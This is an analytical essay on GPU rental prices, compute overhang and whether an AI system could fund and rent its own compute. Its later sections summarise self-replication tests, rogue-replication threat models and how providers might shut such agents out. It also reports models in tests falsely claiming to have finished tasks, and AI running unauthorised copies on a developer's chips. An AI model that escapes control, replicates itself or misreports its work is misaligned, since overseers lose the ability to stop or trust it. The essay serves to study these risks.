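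Yudkowsky's 2008 story of an AI that expands onto thousands of times more hardware in minutes depends on an overhang. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made the argument more systematically in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the possibility that when human-level software arrived, enough computing power would already exist to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He considered fast hardware progress a reason to expect a more sudden transition.

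The argument depends on software being the last obstacle. If hardware is the last obstacle, developers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can afford enough compute, leaving little spare for it to expand into.

However, modern training methods create a different kind of overhang even when hardware is the obstacle, because any developer that can train a large model already has the chips to run a great many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes about two, so the compute used to train a model can process three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is nearly 50 trillion tokens. Spread over the 72 days of training, this is about 8 million tokens per second, enough for some 230,000 simultaneous tasks at 35 tokens per second on the same 16,000 H100s. In practice the number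 would be lower, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when running a model than when training it.

### Does an overhang exist today?

A leading developer already uses a large share of the world's AI compute, which limits how much more it could acquire from existing hardware. OpenAI used between a ninth and a seventh of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If it had obtained every other AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown seven- to ninefold, far less than the factor of five thousand that Yudkowsky's scenario needed.

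Leading developers also build their systems to use the compute they have. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's stock is growing now. When a developer finishes a new model, it can load the model onto the chips that ran the old one, and the new model may go from doing no tasks to doing millions within days. The old model was already doing millions of tasks on those chips, so the developer ends up with about as many copies of a more capable model, or fewer if the new model needs more memory.

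The chips are also in heavy use. Demand for AI chips was still greater than supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Demand for text from AI models is less certain. Epoch AI put it at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second in the spring of 2026. The upper figure is only a fifth of what the newest Nvidia chips could produce with short requests, but eight times what they could produce with very long ones.

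Demand has been growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about eighteen months. The same chips also have to run all the training and research, which Epoch AI's comparison leaves out.

If an AI system that acquires compute for itself starts as one instance on sixteen H100s, the world's stock is 2.5 million times what it needs. The overhang is therefore enormous if we count all existing hardware. But other people own those chips and are using them, so the system would have to outbid current customers or take the chips by stealth. Its growth would depend on how much access it could get, whereas the early writers had pictured computers that were idle or poorly defended.

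### How falling costs could bring an overhang back

Even if chips are scarce for today's best models, there could be plenty for equally capable systems later. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, with the stock of chips growing 2.6-fold a year, the number of copies the world could run at a given level would rise more than twentyfold a year. That estimate is probably too high, since part of the fall in cost may come from thinner profit margins rather than lower hardware needs. Even so, a model that only a few companies can run in large numbers today may need only a small share of the world's chips in two years.

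Whether this produces an overhang depends on how suddenly costs fall. If they fall gradually, people find more uses for the cheaper models, developers put the savings into larger models, and the chips stay busy. But if a developer with 200,000 instances of its best model suddenly found a way to run the same model on a tenth of the hardware, it could have 2 million instances as soon as it installed the new software. An AI system doing the developer's research might make that discovery itself.

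Weak demand could also leave chips idle. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute they project served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers don't appear for the rest, owners will have a strong reason to rent their idle chips cheaply to anyone who can pay.

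## How much compute can be rented at short notice, and what does it cost?

Most AI chips are committed under multi-year contracts, so a customer who wants GPUs this week can rent only what is left. That amount changed a great deal during 2026. In the spring, a customer could struggle to find 64 GPUs. By the end of November, one owner was looking for new customers for 50,000.

### Ways to rent a GPU

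The largest providers, called hyperscalers, are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that sell a broad range of computing services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are smaller firms that mainly rent out GPUs.

An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Interruptible (spot) rental usually costs less, but the provider can take the machines back at short notice. Interruptions matter little for work that comes in small separate pieces, such as answering queries. A training run on interruptible machines has to save its progress often and may have to wait for replacement machines.

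A customer who reserves capacity commits to paying for it for months or years. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most rental business is in contracts of at least six months. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The leading developers sign for four or five years and take whole clusters, often of 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or more. Providers like long contracts because lenders accept them as backing for the loans that pay for the hardware. Providers also want part of the money up front, typically 25% according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

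In January 2026, renting an H100 cost $1.50 to $2.05 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.20 to $3.00 on demand. By April, the discount for a one-year commitment was no longer reliable. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing data collected by the startup Silicon Data, reported that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure future supply.

On-demand prices are a poor guide to a shortage. Most providers post a fixed price and change it only when too many of their machines sit idle or when their machines stay fully rented. When demand rises, machines run out before the price goes up, so a posted price doesn't guarantee that a customer can rent anything. SemiAnalysis's H100 index, which combines prices from many providers, was $2.82 an hour in January and $2.80 in March, although on-demand H100s had sold out in February.

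### How long it takes to get GPUs

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the delay between deciding to rent compute and being able to use it was close to zero for rentals of up to about $30 million. Cloud companies would often provide hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Amazon limited customers to 512 GPUs for an initial two weeks, with extensions later. Google limited them to 1,024 of its TPUs and needed between six hours' and three days' notice. A thousand H100s running for two months could perform roughly 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

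The estimate did not hold in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight servers of H100s or H200s, 64 GPUs in all, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Customers kept on-demand machines even when they didn't need them, for fear of not getting them back, and some sublet part of their clusters. Other customers had already booked all the new capacity coming online before August or September. Someone who started looking in April might therefore have waited about five months, whereas a year earlier the wait could have been a few hours.

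SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has some incentive to describe the market as dramatic. But providers' behaviour later in the year fits its account. At the end of September, Nebius said it could immediately sell all of its 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

### Prices during 2026

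Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in late 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By March 2026, the middle of the range had risen from $1.70 to $2.35, although most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand for AI agents that write software, and partly to a steep rise in memory prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new servers.

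Prices for Blackwell chips rose faster. The B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on an index from the rental marketplace Ornn, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Nebius raised its on-demand price for the B300 from $6.10 in May to $9.50 on 1 October, and for the H100 from $2.95 to $4.50.

That $4.50 was well above what most customers were paying for H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which gives more weight to large deals, stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. The median of 36 advertised on-demand prices that week was $3.53. The two figures cover different providers and dates, so the $0.79 gap is not purely a negotiated discount. Even so, cost estimates based on advertised prices will probably be too high for large customers.

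The cost also depends on the type of chip, as the late November prices in this table show. The first price column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The other two give those prices divided by each chip's arithmetic speed and by its memory, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour, 28 November 2026 | Price per H100e-hour | Price per 100 GB of memory per hour |
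|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $2.95 | $3.70 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $6.88 | $4.90 |
| B200 | $9.52 | about $4.20 | about $5.30 |
| B300 | $10.85 | about $4.80 | about $3.80 |

The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, and customers were paying more than twice as much for it. Prices follow memory more closely than arithmetic, as expected if many customers rent chips to run large models. The older H100 was the cheapest both per unit of arithmetic and per gigabyte of memory, although spreading a model over more chips requires more communication between them.

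On 1 December, S&P Global, best known in commodity markets for its oil and gas prices, began publishing daily prices for these same four chips. The sixteen prices cover on-demand and interruptible rental, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They may soon give buyers a more standard measure, but cloud companies and traders have yet to adopt them widely.

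### What changed in late November

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia chips. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% within a few weeks, according to the summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One cause was a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, which left more chips for American customers. More expensive loans and delays in building data centres had also reduced demand.

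SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. Its contracts let either side leave with 90 days' notice, so a large block of chips can become available much sooner than under the usual five-year deal.

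Hourly prices fell much less than the reported 30 to 40%. 证券时报's *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？* checked the report against Ornn's figures at the start of December. Over the previous month, the B200 had fallen about 2% and the B300 almost 11%, while the H200 had risen 8% to $6.70 an hour. These prices swing widely, so the size of the change depends heavily on the dates compared. Parekh's figures, also from Ornn, put the H200 16% below its early-November peak and the B300 24% below its mid-October peak. EconoTimes reported that the H200 rose 14.7% in the week to 28 November.

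Prices for long contracts may have fallen further because they depend on expected rents in later years. JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A customer who expects chips to be plentiful next year has little reason to commit to this year's rent until 2031. The size of the fall is uncertain. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, said that the three- to five-year leases it had just signed for B200s and B300s were 20% below the average October price. Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. As a seller of such clusters, he was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in saying so.

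In early December, GPUs had become easier to find but were still expensive. 证券时报 cites listings from the price-comparison site GetDeploying in which the H100 still cost 32% more than a year earlier and the B300 80% more. Some of the newly available capacity came from other renters. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers described AI startups that were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. These startups were not all failing, since one was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its AI business, according to Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. The startups had signed long contracts to be sure of getting chips, and kept paying for them between training runs.

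Nobody has published a count of the GPUs free to rent on a given day. Epoch AI's figure of hundreds to low thousands was plausible again because SpaceX was offering small clusters and the resale market was growing. A customer who could wait a month or more could also rent tens of thousands of H200s from SpaceX.

### What a monthly budget buys

A month has about 730 hours, so the number of GPUs that a customer can rent continuously is

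$$\text{GPUs} = \frac{\text{monthly budget}}{\text{hourly price} \times 730}$$

At $3 an hour per GPU, close to the late-November price of an H100, $1 million a month rents 457 GPUs. The table also shows how many copies of a trillion-parameter model the budget could run, again assuming that each copy uses sixteen H100s and handles 200 tasks.

| Monthly budget | H100s at $3 an hour | Instances | Tasks at once |
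|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 16 | 1 | 200 |
| $1 million | 457 | 28 | 5,600 |
| $10 million | 4,570 | 285 | 57,000 |
| $100 million | 45,700 | 2,850 | 570,000 |

The last row is about 0.3% of the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI counted in January 2026, or 0.1% of the roughly 40 million that existed by September. If those chips were in one place, with fast links and 40% utilisation, they could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in a month, a little more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The $1 million budget would buy a hundredth as many operations, about the number used to train Covenant-72B.

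By this arithmetic, one instance costs about as much per month as a few well-paid employees, and a company with $100 million could go from none to thousands. The first rows of the table are realistic when GPUs are easy to rent, but the last row is not, because it assumes that a customer can rent 45,700 GPUs at the same price per GPU as renting one.

### Why large orders cost more

Even the budget of $1 million a month would rent 57 servers, seven times the order that half of the providers could not fill in the spring of 2026. Spending $100 million a month would require about ninety reservations of the largest size that Amazon allowed in 2025. Leading developers rent clusters of similar size for four or five years, and a provider that can find such a tenant will not usually hold the chips for a customer who wants them for a month. A one-year contract for 45,700 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour comes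 to $1.2 billion, so the customer would need $300 million, or three months' budget, for a 25% prepayment before starting the first machine.

If there are no idle chips, a new customer can get them only by offering enough for other customers to give theirs up. How much the price must rise depends on how sensitive those customers are to it. Suppose that a 1% rise in price makes them use ε percent less. A buyer who wants a share *s* of the chips on the market then has to push the price up to

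$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} \times (1 - s)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

As an illustration, suppose the short-term market consists of 1 million H100s at $3 an hour, and ε is 0.5. At that price, $100 million a month would rent 45,700 GPUs, or 4.6% of the market. But renting that many would raise the price by about 10%, so the same budget would rent only about 42,000. Renting half the market would quadruple the price to $12 an hour and cost $4.4 billion a month, compared with $1.1 billion at the original price.

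No one knows the value of ε, but it was probably low in early 2026. SemiAnalysis thinks that AI tools were then worth five to ten times what companies paid for them. If so, rents would have to rise a lot before many customers gave up their chips. Contracts further reduce the short-term response, since a customer with a three-year lease may not be free to hand over the machines. Because providers post fixed prices, a large buyer is likely to find chips sold out well before the price has risen to its new level.

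Evidence from actual deals is mixed on how the size of an order affects its price. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, or about $11.20 per GPU-hour. That was roughly twice the spot price at the time, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *why compute might get 10x more expensive*. He explains that leading developers can't rely on spot machines because they have to protect their models' weights and their customers' data and need many chips together. By the end of November, spot prices had risen to about $10 or $11, and the difference had almost disappeared. SpaceX's smaller tenants had been paying more than Google, at $15 an hour. A large customer can get a good price from an owner with a whole cluster to fill, but will pay more for each additional batch if it has to collect thousands of GPUs from many providers in a tight market.

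### Could better AI make compute ten times dearer?

Patel argues that the main rise in chip rents is still to come. He reasons that if one H100e could run an AI as good as a human software engineer who costs $250,000 a year, the chip should rent for about that much, or $28.50 an hour. Patel calls this fifteen times the spot price, though it is just under ten times the $2.95 an hour that an H100 cost in late November.

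Patel concludes that chip owners will take part of AI companies' growing revenue through higher rents. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, but developers' compute only threefold. If both continued, revenue per chip would have to more than triple every year. Companies can get some of that increase by moving chips from research to serving customers, but they don't want to because they would fall behind on the next model. They can also raise their profit margins, but Patel calculates that margins would have to reach about 95% by the end of 2027 to explain the growth alone, which he finds hard to believe.

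That can happen only if supply doesn't catch up with demand. Patel breaks the threefold growth down into 1.4-fold from better chip technology, 1.2-fold from new factories and 1.8-fold from AI chips taking over production lines that used to make other products. He expects this last source of growth to run out within a year or two. He also admits that predictions of scarcity have often been wrong, and cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who lost a 1980 bet that a set of metals would become more expensive.

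The most important objection from readers of Patel's essay was that he treats the value of a chip's work as its price. People pay far less for water than it is worth to them because suppliers compete to sell it. If many companies offer AI engineers, competition should likewise push the price of their work down towards the cost of providing it. Patel had anticipated this objection, arguing that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, so millions of AI engineers might not either. But immigrants arrive slowly and spend their wages in the country, whereas a developer can copy an AI engineer at once, and the copies buy very little. A salary of $250,000 also partly reflects American living costs and limits on immigration, which have nothing to do with chips.

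One reader compared AI with Bitcoin mining. The Bitcoin network pays out a fixed amount however many machines take part, so each machine earns less as miners add more, until rents barely cover costs. The same reader thought this comparison partly supports Patel. AI has no fixed payout, so chip owners could keep earning high rents as long as chipmaking equipment, memory or electricity remains scarce.

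The $250,000 figure also depends on how many chips an AI engineer needs. If one AI engineer used a whole sixteen-chip instance, each chip would earn only $1.80 an hour, less than an H100 already costs. If an instance could do the work of 200 engineers at once, each chip would earn over $350 an hour at today's salaries, and the fall in salaries would matter far more than the number of chips.

Higher compute rents would not necessarily price out today's less valuable uses of AI, such as making short videos, though Patel predicts they will. As several readers pointed out, the compute needed for a given quality of output keeps falling. Even at Epoch AI's slowest estimate, a ninefold fall in cost per year, this would offset a tenfold rise in rents in little over a year. Similarly, between late August and late November 2026, the rent of a B200 rose 48% while Anthropic's price per token fell 49%,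 according to Parekh's figures.

Patel's argument about chip supply is stronger than the one about wages. Chip production cannot expand quickly, so a jump in what AI can earn would raise GPU rents for at least a few years, though probably not to the level of an engineer's salary. Higher rents would most hurt anyone without revenue from a leading model. At $28.50 per GPU-hour, $1 million a month would rent 48 GPUs, enough to run three instances, while the same budget now pays for 28 instances.

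## Could an AI system earn money and rent its own compute?

In late 2026, renting sixteen H100s to run one instance of a trillion-parameter model cost about $35,000 a month. To pay for this itself, an AI system would need an account with a cloud provider and somewhere to keep money. It would have to pass any identity check, get a working copy of itself running on the rented machines, and earn more than they cost. It would also have to avoid giving the provider a reason to close the account.

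*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels on the way to an AI that could do all of this. At the first level, a person supplies the agent's accounts and money and can stop it by shutting down the program. At the second, the agent holds its own money and covers its own costs, but it still depends on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has. A third-level agent can start copies of itself on other machines, and a fourth-level agent can also change its own code and strategies when conditions change. Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility because most of the parts already exist, but they find little evidence that any agent can support itself for long under realistic conditions.

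Holding money is probably the easiest step. An AI system has no legal identity, so it can't open an ordinary bank account, but it can spend the money in a cryptocurrency wallet if it has the keys. According to Qu and colleagues, some companies that sell access to models or cloud servers accept cryptocurrency.

The system also needs a model to run. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their best models, so one of these models could not run itself on a rented GPU unless it had also obtained its own weights. The system could instead run an open model, or pay a company per token to use a better one. Paying per token is much cheaper for a small operation, but the seller can cut the system off.

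### How AI systems perform in tests

In April 2025, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published *RepliBench*, which tests many of these steps. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four abilities: obtaining money and compute, obtaining a model's weights, getting copies to run on new machines, and keeping them running for long periods. For safety, the institute ran the tasks in a closed environment, with simulated cloud providers and payment companies where possible.

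Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest version of each family was counted. These scores count a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts at each task will pass about half of its tasks. In practice a model might not get ten attempts, because a real cloud provider might close the account after the first failure.

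The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, although the institute expected later models to do much better. They also had trouble setting up copies that kept running and getting weights past realistic security.

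Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute saw models notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, skip parts of a task that seemed unethical, or report that they had finished when they had done nothing.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now far behind the best models. The AI Security Institute repeated the tests in the third quarter of 2025. The five best models were still strongest at obtaining compute and money and weakest at getting copies to run and keeping access to the machines, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But general skill at long tasks was improving quickly. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

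Even a perfect score on *RepliBench* would not prove that a model could carry out the whole sequence, because the institute tests each step separately. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark of self-replication, does not cover earning money or buying compute because they are too complex to simulate.

More recent experiments have mostly studied AI systems that take over other people's machines instead of renting. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, showed in a laboratory that models could copy themselves onto vulnerable computers and start working replicas there, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In October 2026, Anthropic described tests with household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the individual steps of spreading to new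 devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence. When Anthropic removed some of the security steps, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

Anthropic expected small models to manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that such a system "would be challenging to shut down" because there is no central place to switch it off. But Anthropic also thought it would spread slowly. At one byte per weight, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 GB, far more memory than a smart oven has. A network of such devices would therefore add little to the compute of a leading model, which needs whole servers with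 fast memory, and the owners of those servers can turn them off.

### Spending a user's money

By late 2026, an agent with no money or legal identity of its own could lawfully buy things by using its user's. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through the accounts their users connect.

Agents can also buy cloud services this way. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions and put software online. The user first signs in to the payment company Stripe. When the agent chooses a service, Stripe confirms the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account if the user has none. Cloudflare issues a digital key that lets the agent use the account, and Stripe sends a payment token, so the agent never sees the user's card number. The user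 has to accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to approve some steps, but doesn't need to fill in forms or visit the website.

By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider. At $3 an hour, that would rent one H100 for 33 hours, less than a twentieth of a month. But users can raise the limit, and a business could give an agent a much larger budget.

An agent that rents compute through its user's account doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the user already has. The AI Security Institute thought that the models it tested would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human helpers, and a willing user removes many of those barriers. But the user also receives the bills, can withdraw permission and may be responsible for what the agent does. An agent with a high spending limit might rent more compute than its user intended, though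 only until it reached the limit or the user noticed. If the user wants the agent to expand, the case is more like a developer scaling its own system.

### Do agents earn more than they cost?

An agent supports itself if the revenue it can expect at least covers its costs. Qu and colleagues divide the costs into five parts:

$$\text{expected revenue} \geq \text{running the model} + \text{outside tools} + \text{servers and storage} + \text{transaction fees} + \text{failed attempts}$$

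Failed attempts can be the largest cost for an unreliable agent. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as game development and architectural design, Qu and colleagues report a success rate of 2.5% for a leading agent. At that rate, the agent completes one project in forty, so if a project pays $200, the average attempt can cost at most $5 for the agent to break even. Clients would probably stop hiring it well before the fortieth attempt. Models have improved a lot at long tasks since 2025, so today's agents should do better.

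There is little evidence about actual earnings. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Benavides of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. Renting a single H100 at $3 an hour costs $504 a week, so the agent earned about 40% of the rent for one chip. The sixteen chips needed for a trillion-parameter model would have cost about forty times what it earned.

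A cheaper model changes the result. The Chinese company MiniMax has reported that an agent using its M2.5 model can cost about $1 an hour to run. A week at that rate costs $168, which would have left $32 for all other expenses. It is therefore hard to tell from revenue alone whether an agent made a profit. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and costs.

Cost per task also depends on how much work an agent can find. Sixteen H100s cost $48 an hour whether they handle one task or many. If the agent has one paying client at a time, that client's work must bring in $48 an hour to cover the rent. With 200 tasks running at once, each has to bring in only 24 cents an hour. A system that rents its own hardware therefore needs many customers from the start, whereas one that pays by the token can begin with a single job.

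AI systems often do work that is worth more than the compute costs. Businesses bid up GPU rents during 2026 because they expected to profit from the chips. But those businesses choose the tasks, check the results, deal with customers and take responsibility for mistakes. An agent working for itself would have to do all of this. Qu and colleagues point out that small errors early in a long project can build up and spoil the result, which matters more when no person is checking.

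### How fast could earnings pay for growth?

Suppose that an AI system rents GPUs at $3 an hour, or $2,190 a month. It pays the rent at the beginning of each month, and by the end each GPU has brought in $2,409, 10% more than it cost. Ten GPUs then produce enough surplus to rent an eleventh for the following month. If the system reinvests everything, its fleet grows by 10% a month and doubles in a little over seven months. In general, if earnings exceed costs by a fraction *m*, then

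$$\text{doubling time} = \text{payment cycle} \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+m)}$$

where the payment cycle is the time between paying the rent and receiving the earnings. The table uses a cycle of one month. Its last column starts with one sixteen-chip instance and ends with 45,700 GPUs, which cost $100 million a month at this price.

| Earnings above rent | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 45,700 GPUs |
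|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 months | 1.8 times | 14 years |
| 10% | 7 months | 3.1 times | 7 years |
| 25% | 3 months | 15 times | 3 years |
| 50% | 7 weeks | 130 times | 20 months |
| 100% | 1 month | 4,100 times | just under a year |

At 10%, the system would grow slightly faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which has been growing 2.6-fold a year. It would still fall further behind OpenAI, whose compute grew about fourfold a year, or 12% a month, up to the end of 2025. To catch up with a leading developer after starting with sixteen chips, the system would need a much higher profit margin for several years or a large sum of money at the beginning.

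A shorter payment cycle would speed up growth. If customers paid weekly and GPUs were rented by the week, the same 10% surplus would double the fleet in about seven weeks. Longer contracts would tie up more money. A one-year contract with a quarter of the rent due in advance would require an initial payment of $6,570 per GPU, three times as much as paying a month ahead.

The calculation also assumes that every new GPU earns as much as the last, which becomes less likely as the fleet grows. The system would take the best-paid work first, and its copies would increasingly compete with each other for the rest. Other people can rent the same chips and run the same open models, so any easy way to earn 10% more than the rent would attract competitors. Established companies would have advantages over a self-funded system, such as customers who trust them and cheaper long-term contracts. The leading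 developers would also have better models, which they don't sell to everyone on equal terms.

Rents would also rise as the fleet grew. In the earlier example of a short-term market with 1 million H100s, a buyer who took 4.6% of the chips pushed the price up by about 10%. That increase would eliminate a 10% surplus, so the fleet would stop growing at around 46,000 GPUs even if its earnings per chip never fell. A system that earned twice the original rent could keep expanding until it had 29% of that market.

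Providers could stop growth at a much smaller size by closing accounts. Suppose they shut down a fraction *d* of the fleet each month, and the system loses both the rent it has paid and the earnings from those machines. The fleet then changes by a factor of (1 + *m*)(1 − *d*) each month. With a surplus of 10%, growth stops if providers shut down one-eleventh of the fleet each month. With a surplus of 100%, they would have to shut down half. Qu and colleagues give a similar condition in terms of rates, in which a population of agents survives if it can start new copies faster than others can shut them down. A fleet with low profits would fail to meet this condition even if providers were fairly inattentive.

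### Could providers keep such systems out?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI agents outside anyone's control could earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale, though its authors disagreed about how likely this was.

METR calculated that the agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5% of one type of email fraud. At $3 an hour, an income of $300 million a year would rent about 11,400 H100s. These could run some 700 instances of a trillion-parameter model, which together could work on 140,000 tasks at once. An operation of this size would be a large criminal organisation, but it would have only about 0.03% of the world's AI compute.

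The main objection is that providers could shut such agents out of most of the compute supply. Stopping every online crime is hard, but the agents would have to turn the proceeds into compute, and a relatively small number of companies own most of the advanced chips. The agents would also leave more traces as they ran more copies and did more business. Providers look more closely at a customer who rents a whole cluster than at one who rents a single server by the hour, because they want to know who will pay for the cluster over several years.

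However, an agent could keep running on a small share of the supply. A few servers are enough to run a capable model, thousands of legitimate businesses rent the same kind of servers, and some sellers check very little about their customers. Since separate tasks need little communication between machines, the agent's servers could be in different countries and belong to different companies. Shutting down every copy would require many providers and governments to cooperate, and some might have little interest in helping.

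These arguments are compatible, because one is about how large a population of agents could grow and the other is about whether anyone could eliminate it. Renting 5% of the world's roughly 40 million H100e would cost $4.4 billion a month at $3 per H100e-hour, which is more than Anthropic was spending on compute each month in the third quarter of 2026. No unidentified customer could spend that much unnoticed, but a few hundred rented servers would be much easier to miss.

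The leading developers would also keep growing. If they continued to train better models on far more chips, agents that had escaped control would fall behind, and the developers' systems could help find them. The agents would matter more if governments made the developers slow down, since the agents would not obey the limits. But governments able to enforce such a slowdown could probably also restrict who rents GPUs.

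An AI system would avoid most of these problems if it ran copies of itself on its developer's chips without permission. METR studied small deployments of this kind in a separate report in May 2026. Wiblin, a podcaster who discussed the report, says a motive might come from training that rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find.

### What US law requires of cloud providers

American cloud providers check customers mainly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. The US government has tried to require some identity checks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. In October 2023, President Biden extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and added a requirement to report transactions in which foreign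 customers train large AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The department proposed a rule based on both orders in January 2024. It would apply to infrastructure as a service, the type of cloud computing in which customers rent machines and decide what to run on them. Each American provider would need a written programme for collecting information about its customers and verifying the identity of the foreign ones. Providers would have to ask all new customers for some information to find out which were foreign.

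The rule was still a proposal in the spring of 2026, according to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in telling cloud companies to prepare. It says that providers will have a year to comply once the department publishes a final version. Even if the department had published it in early December 2026, providers would have had until late 2027. VOVE ID also says that by January 2026 the department had included identity checks in the conditions of its export licences for advanced AI chips.

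The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was not written with AI customers in mind. It defines a customer as "any individual or entity who contracts with" a provider. An AI system has no legal standing to make a contract, so the checks would presumably apply to the person or company that held the account. If an agent used an American user's account with permission, the user would pass, and the rule would not require the provider to ask whether a person or a program was choosing what to rent.

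Export controls leave a related gap. US law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but the restrictions do not clearly cover renting the same chips over the internet, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS. Senator McCormick's office (2025) went further, saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had no authority to require a licence for such access.

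The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau that authority. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. At the end of July, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, described the bill as still moving through Congress. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

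The Senate version comes closer to addressing AI systems that act for themselves. MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* reports that the dangers listed in the Senate version include the training of AI systems designed to evade human oversight. But that wording is about people who train such a system on rented chips, not a system that rents them itself. IAPS also thinks the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition.

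Meanwhile, in November 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to issue an interim final rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. An agency can put such a rule into effect before considering public comments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. This is probably the same rule on Southeast Asian data centres that contributed to that month's surplus of chips.

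## How fast can new hardware be built?

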